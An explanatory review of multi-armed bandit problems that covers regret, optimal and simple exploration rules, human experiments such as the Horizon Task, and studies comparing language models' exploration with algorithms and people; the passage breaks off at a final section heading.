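# Human exploration in multi-armed bandit experiments as a benchmark for machine decision-makers

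## The bandit problem and the ways of scoring a player

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose payoffs are unknown. Each arm pays out at random from its own distribution, and after each choice the player sees only what the chosen arm paid. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. The player is like a gambler with a limited number of coins and a row of slot machines whose odds are unknown. Trying an unfamiliar machine provides information (exploration), while playing the one with the best record aims for the best immediate return (exploitation). These aims compete because each coin can go into only one machine.

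The bandit problem began in medicine. In 1933 William Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, asked why a trial of two treatments should keep splitting its patients evenly when the early results already favor one. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, recounts the later history, including the mathematician Peter Whittle's recollection that the problem so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that somebody proposed dropping it over Germany. In the 1950s Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush ran mice through a T-shaped maze with food at an unpredictable end, then had people play a two-lever machine built for the purpose, and the bandit became a tool for studying how people learn. Since about 2022 researchers have also given these games to language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, and used people's results as a human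 baseline for judging them. What can be concluded from that baseline depends on what counts as playing well and what a score leaves out.

### Why the better average can be the wrong choice

A player has two slot machines, A and B, each of which pays one point or nothing on each pull. The player has pulled A hundreds of times and can be sure that it pays 60 percent of the time, but has pulled B only twice and won once. Ten pulls remain. A has the better average, 0.6 against 0.5, and would be the right choice if only one pull remained.

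With ten pulls left, staying with A is not the best choice. If every payout rate for B from 0 to 1 was equally likely before its first pull, the chance of a win on B's next pull is (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2), which is 2/4 for now. Staying with A earns 6.00 points on average. A cautious plan earns slightly more. The player pulls B, goes back to A for good at the first loss, and settles on B if it wins twice in a row.

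- Half the time B loses at once. The player has nothing from that pull and nine pulls of A to come, worth 5.40.
- Half the time B wins. That is one point, and the estimate for B rises to 3/5. The next pull of B wins with probability 0.6, which lifts the estimate to 4/6 and makes the last eight pulls worth 5.33, for a total of 7.33. It loses with probability 0.4, and the player returns to A with a total of 5.80. The average of this branch is 6.72.

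The plan is worth 0.5 × 5.40 + 0.5 × 6.72 = 6.06 points. The 0.06-point gain is small, but it comes from pulling the machine with the worse record. A disappointing trial lowers the player's score by a fraction of a point once, while a good discovery raises it on every later pull. The horizon, the number of choices still to be made, therefore matters a great deal. With seven pulls left, this plan only breaks even, and with fewer it is a net loss.

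### Regret

The usual score in bandit research is regret, the reward a player loses by not always choosing the best arm. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines it as follows. Let M be the mean payoff of the best arm and m(aₜ) the mean payoff of the arm chosen on pull t. Over T pulls,

R(T) = T × M − Σ m(aₜ), with the sum running over all T pulls.

Suppose A's true payout rate is 60 percent and B's is 80 percent. A player who puts all ten coins into A has a regret of 10 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.6 = 2.0. If B's true rate is instead 40 percent, a player who tries it three times and then switches to A has a regret of 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6. The formula uses the true means and ignores luck, so a player who wins all three plays on B still has a regret of 0.6. Only the experimenter, who set the odds, can calculate it.

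Regret, unlike total points, lets one compare play across games with different odds, since a careless player can earn more from a rich pair of machines than a careful player earns from a poor pair. It still needs a reference point. In *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation*, Ding, Feng and Rong (2022) had students play one two-armed game each, for 100 or 200 pulls, with payout rates of either 0.4 and 0.5 or 0.6 and 0.4. Over 100 pulls, choosing by coin toss would produce an average regret of 5 points with the first pair of rates and 10 with the second. A regret of 5 therefore matches guessing in the first game but is half what guessing would produce in the second.

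Zero regret is also the wrong target, because regret compares the player with someone who knew the best arm from the start. On the first pull of two unfamiliar arms, every player loses, on average, half the difference between the arms' mean payoffs.

### The optimal policy

A fairer ceiling is the optimal policy, the rule that earns the most expected reward given what a player can know. For a game with a known number of pulls, the method for finding it is dynamic programming, which works from the end of the game back to the beginning. On the last pull information has no further use, so the optimal player takes the arm with the higher chance of paying. One pull earlier, the player adds up two things for each arm: the chance that it pays now, and the average value of the final pull given what this payoff will have revealed. The arm with the larger sum is the right choice for that record of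 wins and losses. The same step then applies to the pull before, and so on to the start. In symbols, with n pulls left and p the arm's current chance of paying,

V(record, n) = the largest, over arms, of p + p × V(record plus a win, n − 1) + (1 − p) × V(record plus a loss, n − 1).

The exact solution is easy to state but can be hard to compute because the number of possible records grows quickly. For two win-or-lose arms, a record is just four counts, the wins and losses on each arm. A ten-pull game has 715 records at which the player might have to choose, and a 100-pull game has about 4.4 million. A computer can handle that easily, and Jacko shows that exact solutions are feasible for much larger two-armed games than researchers commonly believe. But with four arms, the 100-pull game has some 326 billion records. If payoffs come in graded amounts or drift over time, win and loss counts no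 longer capture everything the player knows.

The table also depends on beliefs held before the first pull, which matters when the player is a person. The example above treated every payout rate for B as equally likely. Someone who expects most slot machines to pay badly would fill in parts of the table differently, and would not be wrong to do so.

The best strategy is much easier to compute when the game has no last pull and each point is worth a little less the longer it takes to arrive. For example, a point on the next pull might count as 0.95 of a point now, the one after as 0.95², and so on. John Gittins showed in the 1970s that the player of this discounted game can compute a single number for each arm from that arm's record alone, and will do best by always pulling the arm with the highest number. With ten arms, the player solves ten small problems instead of one enormous one. The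 number, called the Gittins index, is roughly the sure payment per pull that would leave the player indifferent between taking it and playing on with the arm, free to quit at any time. An arm with a short record has an index above its average because the player can keep pulling it if it does well and quit if it doesn't.

The Gittins index is a shortcut that depends on steady discounting. In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) describe it as the special case and planning over every possible history as the general one. The index is only an approximation in an experiment with an announced final pull. It may also describe people poorly. Ding and colleagues point to earlier work in which fairly simple rules fitted human bandit choices better than policies based on the index.

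### Four simple rules

Most researchers use simple rules, both as opponents for a machine and as descriptions of how a person plays. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that shows how these rules differ. A player has pulled arm A 1,000 times and won 600 times, arm B 1,000 times and won 400 times, and arm C five times and won twice. The average payoff of arm a so far, Q(a), is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for both B and C. B is almost certainly worse than A, but five pulls are too few to tell whether C is.

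A purely greedy player would take A, now and probably for ever. Epsilon-greedy adds a little blind chance. With probability 1 − ε the player takes the arm with the best average, and with probability ε picks among all K arms at random. As *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) sets it out,

P(best-looking arm) = 1 − ε + ε/K, and P(any other arm) = ε/K.

Softmax grades the choice by the averages:

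P(a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(b)), with the sum over all arms b.

Here β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows the choices follow the averages more strictly. The value of β depends on the payoff scale. Identical behaviour gives a β a hundred times smaller when the same rewards are measured in cents instead of dollars, so two published values are comparable only after the payoffs are converted to the same units.

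The upper confidence bound rule, UCB, adds a bonus for ignorance. With t pulls so far in total and n(a) of them on arm a, the player takes the arm with the largest

Q(a) + c × √(ln t / n(a)).

Slivkins explains that the bonus is the width of a margin of error, so adding it to the arm's observed average gives roughly the highest true average the arm could plausibly have. An arm can score highest because its observed average is high or because it has been pulled only a few times, and either is a reason to try it. Halving the bonus takes four times as many pulls. The constant c is a matter of judgement. It is usually set lower in practice than in the proofs, and *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which tests language models against UCB, sets its constant to 1 because that has worked well.

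Thompson sampling, the rule from the 1933 proposal, turns the record into a belief and then draws from it. For win-or-lose payoffs the belief about an arm's payout rate is a Beta distribution, a curve over the rates from 0 to 1 that narrows as evidence comes in:

for each arm draw θ(a) from Beta(wins + 1, losses + 1), then choose the arm with the largest θ(a).

The draw is a plausible payout rate for the arm, not a simulated win or loss. The player therefore picks each arm with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given the evidence so far.

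| Rule | Arm A (600 of 1,000) | Arm B (400 of 1,000) | Arm C (2 of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Softmax, β = 5 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| UCB, c = 1 (value of the sum) | 0% (0.69) | 0% (0.49) | 100% (1.63) |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | 0% | 18% |

Epsilon-greedy and softmax cannot distinguish B from C because they use only averages. They pull an arm with a thousand disappointing results as often as one with five. Russo and colleagues count half of the exploratory pulls in this example as wasted, and the share rises with the number of bad arms. UCB and Thompson sampling both drop B and explore C. A UCB player switches to C at once. If C keeps yielding 40 percent, the player stays there for nearly ninety pulls, until the bonus shrinks enough for A to look better again, and loses about 17 points. A Thompson player instead pulls C 18 percent of the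 time at first, then less often as the losses accumulate.

These differences determine how fast regret grows. A player with a fixed ε keeps exploring at the same rate, so regret grows linearly with the length of the game. Slivkins proves guarantees that limit regret to roughly T^(2/3) if ε shrinks on a good schedule that ignores the payoffs, and to roughly √T for rules that use the payoffs to guide exploration. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, these limits are 100 and about 32 for a game of 1,000 pulls, and 10,000 and 1,000 for a game of a million. UCB and Thompson sampling have the better guarantee, which makes them natural yardsticks for a machine.

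A player who never explores does worse than one who explores clumsily. In a simulation by Russo and colleagues, three arms give a reward 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time. A greedy player who happens to win twice on the 70 percent arm estimates the untried arms at 50 percent, and keeps pulling the worst arm with growing confidence. *Can large language models explore in-context?* calls this pattern, in which the player never pulls the best arm again after some point in the game, a suffix failure.

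Human experiments are short, so rankings from the theory of long games carry over only loosely. Ding and colleagues studied a family of rules that differ in how quickly exploration declines as a player gains experience. In the limit of very long games, the rate that matches Thompson sampling is best. In games of realistic length, the best rate is generally faster, because there is less time to use what one learns. A person who explores less than Thompson sampling would in a 100-pull game may therefore be playing sensibly.

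### Learning from one payoff at a time

All four rules need an estimate for each arm, and a player needn't remember every payoff to keep one. The standard learning rule is

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (payoff − old estimate).

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the payoff received minus the payoff expected, and the learning rate is the fraction of that error added to the estimate. If a player expects 0.50 from an arm, uses a learning rate of 0.2, and wins a point, the prediction error is 0.50 and the new estimate is 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.60. If the next pull of that arm pays nothing, the error is −0.60 and the estimate falls to 0.48. Estimates for the other arms do not change.

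A learning rate of 1 / (number of pulls of that arm) reproduces the plain average. Arm C above, with two wins in five, would go after another win to 0.4 + (1/6) × 0.6 = 0.5, which is three wins in six. With a constant rate, older payoffs count for less. At 0.2, the latest payoff has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. Giving old payoffs less weight wastes information when an arm's odds never change but helps when they do. The Kalman filter, a more elaborate method, also tracks how uncertain each estimate is and lowers the learning rate as the uncertainty falls.

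A learning rule combined with one of the choice rules makes a choice model, a formula that gives the probability of each choice from past choices and payoffs. Researchers fit such models to people by finding the values of the learning rate, β and the other parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, fitted choice models to three standard games. The first has two arms, whose odds may drift, and is played in rounds of ten pulls. The second has four arms whose payoffs drift throughout 200 pulls. In the third, the experimenter dictates the first four pulls, and the player then chooses freely for one or six more. The models differ in detail, but all assume that people learn a value and an uncertainty for each arm and combine the two to make a choice.

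### What a comparison with people might show

When somebody reports that a machine plays bandits "like a human", the phrase can stand for three different claims.

The weakest way for a machine to match people is to earn as much as they do. Average regret on the same games tests this but reveals little about how either side chose its arms. Suppose each game has 100 pulls and two arms, which pay 0.6 and 0.4. One player pulls the worse arm 20 times in every game, scattered from start to finish. Another picks one arm immediately and pulls it all 100 times, choosing the better arm in four games out of five. Both have an average regret of 4 points. The first explores too much and the second doesn't explore at all, so they are not interchangeable in any setting where a rare complete failure matters more than a steady small loss.

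A stronger claim is that the machine behaves like people, in that its choices depend on the same things in the same way. Testing this requires data on individual choices, which show how often the player switches arms, whether it explores more when the horizon is longer, and whether it chooses an arm because little is known about it (directed exploration) or departs from the best-looking arm at random (random exploration). A machine can match people on some of these measures and not others, so the evidence supports the claim only for the measures that were checked. The claim is also separate from how well the machine plays, since a machine that copied human mistakes would pass and one that played the optimal policy would fail.

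The strongest claim is that the machine uses the same process as people. Matching choices cannot establish this, because different procedures can produce identical choices. In a model from Ding and colleagues, a player adds random noise to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest total. The noise for each arm shrinks as the player pulls it more. This player is described without beliefs or probabilities, but at one setting of the shrinkage its choices are exactly those of a version of Thompson sampling. The player in that version holds a belief about every arm and draws from it.

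Binz and Endres trained small neural networks on two-armed games of ten pulls, with varying limits on how complex a strategy each network could learn, and compared them with the choices of 44 people who had each played 20 such games. For 42 of the 44, the networks as a family accounted for the choices far better than a rule based only on the arms' values, and across the whole group they did better than Thompson sampling or UCB. Binz and Endres present this as a description of people's strategies and do not say how the mind carries them out. Identifying the mental procedure would require other evidence, such as response times, brain or network activity, or a change to the task for which the rival procedures predict different choices.

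## Win-or-lose slot machines: how much reward people and models forgo

The simplest bandit has arms that each give one point or nothing, at fixed odds. Theorists can calculate exactly how a rational player should play it, so economists and psychologists used it to measure how far real players fall short. Gans, Knox and Croson (2007), in *Simple Models of Discrete Choice and Their Performance in Bandit Experiments*, found only four earlier papers on how people choose in such games.

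### Early tests of optimal play

The oldest of the four studies, by Abraham Horowitz in 1973, contains a puzzle that recurs in the later work. According to Gans and colleagues, Horowitz's participants learned from wins and losses roughly as prescribed by Bayes's rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. But they chose too myopically, giving too much weight to the next payoff and too little to what a pull would teach them. They also pulled the inferior arm too often. These two errors seem to conflict, because a myopic player should neglect an uncertain arm.

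Meyer and Shi (1995), in *Sequential Choice Under Ambiguity*, presented the slot machines as airlines. Participants chose repeatedly between an airline whose chance of leaving on time they knew and one whose chance they could learn only by flying with it. Gans and colleagues group the result with Horowitz's, saying that people learned sensibly and leaned toward the immediate payoff in their choices.

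*An experimental analysis of the bandit problem*, by Banks, Olson and Porter, compared two games with an "infinite" horizon. Experimenters usually create such a horizon by giving the game a small chance of ending after every pull. A 5 percent chance of ending has the same effect as valuing each later point at 0.95 of the one before, so the Gittins theory applies. In one game the optimal player is myopic, always taking the arm that looks better now. This can happen when a pull of either arm gives the same amount of information, for instance if the player knows that one arm pays 60 percent and the other 40 percent but not which is which. In the other game the optimal player is never myopic.

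On average, people's behaviour differed between the games in the direction the theory predicts, but individuals followed the theory less closely. In the working paper behind the article, *An Experimental Analysis of the Two-Armed Bandit Program*, the three economists looked at each person's cutpoint, the point at which an arm has done badly enough for the person to abandon it. The cutpoint should stay constant in a game with no approaching end, but it moved for a significant number of people.

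Anderson (2001), in *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, found that people value uncertain arms below their Gittins indices, so they explore too little. Yet they would pay more than the optimal price to learn an arm's true value outright. Anderson thinks the likely causes are a dislike of unknown odds and the shortcuts people take when planning ahead.

Gans and colleagues had a practical reason to ask which rule people follow. Business researchers describe customers who switch suppliers as bandit players, and their models of competition need a simple rule for the customer. The team had people play two-armed games designed so that the Gittins index gave the optimal choice, and then fitted six rules to what they did:

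- Gittins index: the optimal rule for the game.
- Myopic: the same Bayesian learning, followed by a choice of whichever arm has the higher expected payoff right now.
- Simple: a myopic player who sorts arms into "good" and "bad", so that the belief about an arm shrinks to one number, the probability that it is good.
- Last-n: a myopic player who remembers only the last n outcomes.
- Hot hand: stay with an arm until it loses n times in a row.
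- Exponential smoothing: update an estimate with a constant learning rate.

The Gittins index matched people's choices worst, and the rules that are easiest to work with mathematically matched them best overall, though different rules were best for sizeable groups of participants. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* that behavioural scientists judge a model player chiefly by how well it accounts for human choices, while AI researchers want one that performs the task better than its predecessors.

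Gans and colleagues also tested the rules' shared prediction that people stay longer with better arms, and that the length of stay rises faster as the arm's quality increases. Under the hot-hand rule, for example, a player leaves an arm at the first loss, so the average stay is 1/(1 − p) pulls, where p is the arm's chance of paying. That is 2 pulls at 50 percent, 3.3 at 70 percent and 10 at 90 percent. People's stays did lengthen in this accelerating way, but the pattern doesn't show which rule people follow, because several rules predict it.

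In a later comparison, *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, Zhang and Yu (2013) found that people's successive choices were best described by a Bayesian learner who gradually forgets, combined with a partly myopic rule called Knowledge Gradient. The rule values each pull as if it were the last chance to learn anything, so it uses more foresight than a fully myopic player but much less than the optimal one.

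### When an exploring player is only an optimist

All these comparisons depend on what the experimenter assumes people believed before the first pull. Steyvers, Lee and Wagenmakers (2008), in *A Bayesian analysis of human decision-making on bandit problems*, estimated those beliefs instead of assuming them. They had 451 people play games with four arms and 15 pulls, which are small enough to solve by dynamic programming. After merging equivalent records of wins and losses, a computer has to evaluate only 35,876 of them.

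In their model, a player begins with a number of imaginary wins, a, and imaginary losses, b, for every arm. After s real wins and f real losses, the player puts the arm's chance of paying at

(s + a) / (s + f + a + b).

A person with a high a relative to b is optimistic about how often slot machines win. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate how these values affect the optimal choice with a ten-pull game that has two pulls left. Arm 1 is untried, arm 2 has one win and one loss, arm 3 has two wins and three losses, and arm 4 has one loss. If a and b are both 1, the estimated win rates are 0.50, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.33. The optimal choice is arm 1, because trying it would provide more information than pulling arm 2 again. If a = 1 and b = 5, the estimates are 0.17, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.14, and the optimal choice is arm 3, the arm with the most pulls. An observer who assumed a = b = 1 for everyone would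 wrongly conclude that the pessimist explores too little.

Because people make mistakes, the model also includes the rate at which they carry out the optimal choice correctly. Steyvers and colleagues compared it with three simpler strategies. People differed clearly in which strategy described their play and in the beliefs that fitted it, and some measures of their play correlated with general intelligence. Whether these differences persist in the same person is a separate question. The study also distinguishes two measures of performance, the reward a player collects and how closely the player's choices follow the optimal process. The second is less noisy because luck dominates the reward in a game of 15 pulls.

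### A number for over-exploration

Ding and colleagues, in a version of their paper dated October 2026, measured how much people explore. The 123 students in the main sample each played one two-armed game, knowing that the odds were fixed and how long the game would last. The screen showed every past choice and payoff, along with each arm's pull count and average, so memory was hardly an obstacle. The students earned money for every point.

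Only 2 of the 123 students always chose the leading arm, the one with the better average so far. The typical student chose it 64.7 percent of the time, more often when its lead was wide and more often late in the game. In two online replications, with 123 and 303 people, the figure was about 60 percent.

To turn such choices into a measure, Ding and colleagues give each arm a score on every pull:

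score = wins / (pulls + 1) + noise / (pulls + 1)^α.

Wins and pulls are counted separately for each arm, and the noise is a fresh random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The player chooses the arm with the higher score. The exponent α, called the reduction rate of exploration, sets how fast the noise shrinks. For two made-up records, the table gives the formula's probability of choosing the arm that looks worse.

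| α | Arm A has 9 wins in 15, arm B 1 in 3 | Arm A has 40 wins in 63, arm B 6 in 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 35% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 11% | less than 0.01% |

At α = 0.3 sixty further pulls hardly change the player's habits, while at α = 1 the matter is closed.

At α = 0.5, the setting that reproduces a version of Thompson sampling, regret grows like log T on any fixed pair of arms, where T is the number of pulls, and like √T in the worst case. Below 0.5, the player keeps sampling the weaker arm despite ample evidence against it. Regret then grows like (log T)^(1/(2α)) on a fixed pair and, apart from a logarithmic factor, like T^(1 − α) in the worst case. With α = 0.25 and 10,000 pulls, the worst-case rate is 1,000 instead of 100, ignoring constants. If α is even slightly above 0.5, regret becomes almost proportional to T, because the noise fades so quickly that a good arm with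 an unlucky start stops getting pulls before its record can recover.

These results are for endless games. In simulated games of 100 to 2,500 pulls, the best α was generally above 0.5, because settling on the wrong arm loses less reward in a shorter game. For example, when the two arms won 60 and 40 percent of the time and α was 2, about 15 percent of simulated players got stuck on the worse arm. The average loss is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 points per pull, or 3 points in a game of 100 pulls and 300 in a game of 10,000. Exploring at the start gives up reward in both games, so a player in the shorter one does better by accepting more risk of settling on the wrong arm.

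Most participants had an α below the best value for their game, and many were below 0.5. Ding and colleagues call this over-exploration. They also estimated α separately for the two halves of each game, and the averages were 0.44 and 0.47 in the laboratory, 0.30 and 0.37 in the first online replication, and 0.31 and 0.32 in the larger one.

In a follow-up with the 0.6 and 0.4 arms and 100 pulls, always choosing the better arm would earn 60 points on average, and choosing by coin toss would earn 50. The control group of 42 people earned 54.4, so they gave up 5.6 points, more than half of what a coin-tosser gives up. Five practice rounds made no noticeable difference (54.9 points), and doubling the pay lowered the score to 52.2.

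Ding and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to risk aversion. A player whose α is slightly too low earns a little less on average but is less likely to get stuck on the bad arm, so the worst outcomes are milder. Steyvers and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that heavy exploration reflects a taste for risk. The two views concern different risks, since trying an unfamiliar arm is a gamble on the next pull but lowers the chance of never finding the better arm over a whole game.

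Risk aversion cannot explain every participant's choices. A noticeable share had an α so low that a higher one would have both raised their expected reward and reduced their risk. For these people, Ding and colleagues point to error on top of the exploration that learning requires. Another of their checks is consistent with this explanation. During the last ten pulls, they reminded one group how many remained. People who explore on purpose would have reason to stop then, because new information would soon be useless. The reminder raised the rate of choosing the leading arm by half a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

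The word "over-exploration" therefore describes the choices better than the motive. The model predicted the last quarter of each person's game better than most of its rivals, but the hot-hand rule did about as well. A hot-hand player who drops an arm at the first loss will leave an arm that wins 60 percent of the time after about four in ten pulls, even with no interest in learning about the other arm. Fitting α to that player's choices would still produce a low value. This also makes Horowitz's old puzzle less strange, since people can undervalue information and still pull the wrong arm too often if many of their switches have little to do with information.

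### Runs that never return to the best arm

Language models have tended to fail in a different way. The standard early demonstration is *Can large language models explore in-context?*, which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Its results are now out of date as a measure of ability, but its method is still useful for detecting a failure that doesn't show up in total reward.

In the main game, the model chose among five buttons, one of which paid 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. Before each of 100 choices, it received a description of the game and the history so far. The researchers varied the prompt and ran GPT-4 ten times on each version. They counted suffix failures, defined here as runs that never chose the best button in the second half of the game. The reward score ranges from 0, for a player who presses only bad buttons, to 1, for one who presses only the best. The evenness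 score ranges from 0, when some button is never pressed, to 1, when all five are pressed equally often.

| Player | Median reward | Suffix failures | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, with hint, summary and written reasoning | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 |

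GPT-4 with the basic prompt earned more reward than both standard algorithms, but half of its runs permanently stopped choosing the best arm. Some runs found the best arm early and kept choosing it, while others almost never chose it, so the average describes neither group.

The difference is hard to see in a short game because good algorithms are still losing reward to exploration at pull 100. After that their regret grows slowly. If half of all runs never return to the best arm and each loses 0.2 points per pull, the average loss across all runs is 10 points per 100 pulls for as long as the game lasts. The researchers ran the basic prompt 20 times for 500 rounds. In more than 60 percent of the runs, the model chose the best arm only a few times, and it earned much less reward than the algorithms.

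When GPT-4 gave a probability for each arm and a program drew the choice from those probabilities, the suffix failures stopped. But the model then spread its choices almost evenly and did not concentrate on the better arm as evidence came in. Only one of the set-ups tested avoided both faults. It combined a hint to balance exploring and exploiting, a summary of each arm's count and average, and an instruction to reason in writing before answering. Over 40 runs of 200 rounds, it had suffix failures 3 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the raw history replaced the summary.

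The experiment compared GPT-4 with algorithms and included no human players, so it shows that GPT-4 explored worse than UCB but not whether it explored worse than people would.

### High earnings and "rigid" play

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, compared their models with a human figure. They tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as space explorers choosing between Planet X and Planet Y, with 200 runs of 100 trials for each condition. The models could answer with only a single token, here one letter, so they had no room to reason in writing. The instructions did not mention the number of trials, which determines how much exploration is worth. The researchers varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, from strict to very loose.

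In one condition both planets paid out 25 percent of the time. All three models chose X first almost every time, then mostly stayed with whichever planet early luck had favored. Under the strict settings, the models made at least 80 percent of their choices on a single planet in 90 to 97 percent of runs. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3 percent of losses, or about twice per run. In a 2019 experiment by Dan and Loewenstein, people split their choices between two equal options 49 to 51 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 18 points. DeepSeek's average split at one setting was similar, at 50 to 50, but its standard deviation was 45 points, close to the maximum of 50 that would result if it stayed on one planet throughout every run.

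This is evidence that the models spread their choices differently from people. It can't show a difference in reward, because every strategy has zero regret when both arms have the same expected reward.

In the other condition, X gave a reward on 75 percent of pulls and Y on 25 percent. An oracle, a player who knows the odds and always picks the better arm, would earn 75 points on average. Gemini earned 74.2 and GPT-4.1 earned 73.2 under the strict settings, and DeepSeek earned 72.7 under a slightly looser one. Each pull of the worse arm lowers the expected score by half a point, so these scores correspond to about two to five such pulls in a hundred.

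The models' excellent scores may not reflect learning, because the better planet was also the one they chose first out of habit. A program that ignored every payoff and printed X a hundred times would match the oracle exactly. Swapping the labels in half of the runs would have separated learning from a lucky habit.

Wang and colleagues interpret the result as "rigid" exploitation, partly because the models rarely switched after a loss. Their rigidity index is 1 minus the rate of switching after a loss, measured after an opening stretch of trials, and it was 0.93 or higher for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1. But by that stage, a player who has seen X pay three times in four should stay with X after a loss, so an optimal player would also score high. The equal-odds condition supports the claim of rigidity better, because the models committed to an option there on very little evidence.

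Adding randomness did not produce useful exploration. At the most random setting, Gemini's earnings fell to 50.1, what it would get by choosing at random. Invalid answers, which Wang and colleagues blame for the drop, were about 2 percent of the total and scored zero, so they can explain only a point or two. Gemini also chose the worse planet about 35 percent of the time, which by itself lowers its earnings by 17.5 points. No human figure exists for this condition, and the people in the 2019 experiment did not play the models' version of the game.

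### Delegating to peers

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, July 2026) applied the same problem to delegation, where committing to the wrong option has practical consequences. A model had to hand arithmetic questions to one of two other models, one of which answered correctly 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. On each of 50 rounds, the delegating model saw how often it had used each peer and how well that peer had done. The researchers did 30 runs each with Qwen2.5-7B (a small open model), GPT-4 and GPT-5, using UCB as the reference.

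UCB typically chose the better peer in a clear majority of its selections. For all three models, many runs chose the better peer about 50 times and many almost never did. Runs split between the peers in this way even when both were equally good. Qwen often gave nearly all its questions to a peer with a 10 percent success rate when the alternative had 50 percent. GPT-5 explored more than the other two but still often settled on one peer early. None of these three studies of machines covers the current generation of models, since the newest model in any of them is GPT-5, released in 2025.

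Choi and colleagues had no human participants either. The closest human evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, whose arms also differed by 0.1 or 0.2, though in longer games. Their participants seldom committed fully to one arm, and gave more than a third of their choices to the arm with the weaker record. Most of them gave up a moderate amount of reward by hedging, while a model that settles early forgoes almost none if it settles on the better arm and the full difference if it settles on the worse one. The contrast is suggestive, but the odds, horizons and instructions differed, and none of these studies gave people and language models the same game with unequal arms.

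In a further experiment by Choi and colleagues, Qwen could act on correct UCB scores but could not reliably compute them from the formula. The model chose between peers with success rates of 60 and 40 percent, and a run counted as locked in if it chose the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds. With an ordinary prompt, 50 percent of runs locked in and average regret was 20.0. (The games must have been longer than before, since choosing the worse peer for 50 rounds would give a regret of only 10.) Putting the UCB formula in the prompt cut the lock-in rate to 23 percent and regret to 13.5. When a calculator computed the scores and Qwen only had to choose, no runs locked in and regret fell to 9.9, compared with 9.8 for the UCB algorithm itself.

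## The Horizon Task: exploring on purpose and exploring by chance

A player who pulls the arm with the worse record may want to learn about it or may have chosen carelessly. Ordinary bandit games make the two hard to tell apart because people pull the arms they like more often, so the arm they know least about is usually also one that has paid badly. This may be why earlier experiments disagreed about whether people seek information at all. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore–exploit dilemma*, avoided this problem with a two-armed game in which the experimenter dictates the first four pulls. The game, called the Horizon Task, has become the usual test for separating directed from random exploration.

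### Four instructed pulls, then a free choice

Each machine pays between 1 and 100 points per pull. Its payoffs vary around an average with a standard deviation of 8, so about two-thirds of them fall within 8 points of that average. One machine's average is 40 or 60, and the other's is 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points away. Players know that one machine is better and that the averages do not change during a game, but not which one is better or by how much. Every payoff stays on the screen, so players don't have to remember them.

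1. The screen tells the player which machine to pull, four times in a row. In an equal-information game, written [2 2], the player pulls each machine twice. In an unequal-information game, written [1 3], the player pulls one machine once and the other three times.
2. The player then chooses freely, either once or six times. The display shows from the start how long the game will be.
3. A new game begins with two new machines.

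The 31 students in the original experiment each played 320 games, half of each length.

The instructions fix the first four pulls, so how much a player knows about a machine does not depend on how well it has paid. This holds only until the first free choice, because players then pull the machines they like more often. The measures of exploration therefore use only the first free choice in each game.

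Suppose that in an unequal game the left machine has paid 52 on its only pull, and the right machine has paid 61, 55 and 64, an average of 60. With one free choice remaining, the right machine is the obvious pick. With six, the left machine is more interesting, because a single payoff of 52 is compatible with an average anywhere from the high 30s to the high 60s, and a player who finds that it is the better machine can pick it five more times. The two versions show the same four payoffs and differ only in the number of choices remaining, so if people pick the left machine more often in the long version, the extra picks are directed exploration.

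Now suppose that in an equal game the left machine has paid 54 and 50 and the right one 63 and 57, so the averages are again 52 and 60. Pulling the left machine teaches the player no more than pulling the right one, so a wish for information cannot explain choosing the left. Wilson and colleagues attribute that choice to variability in choosing, and count the increase in this variability from short games to long ones as random exploration.

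The short games are included because people differ in habits unrelated to exploring. Some prefer an uncertain machine even when they have no later choices in which to use what they learn, and everybody makes some mistakes. Waltz, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration*, gave the task to 108 patients with schizophrenia and 33 healthy volunteers. About a fifth of the patients almost never chose the less-known machine, even when it clearly paid better. Without the short games, it would be hard to tell a strong dislike of uncertainty from a failure to plan ahead.

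### An information bonus and decision noise

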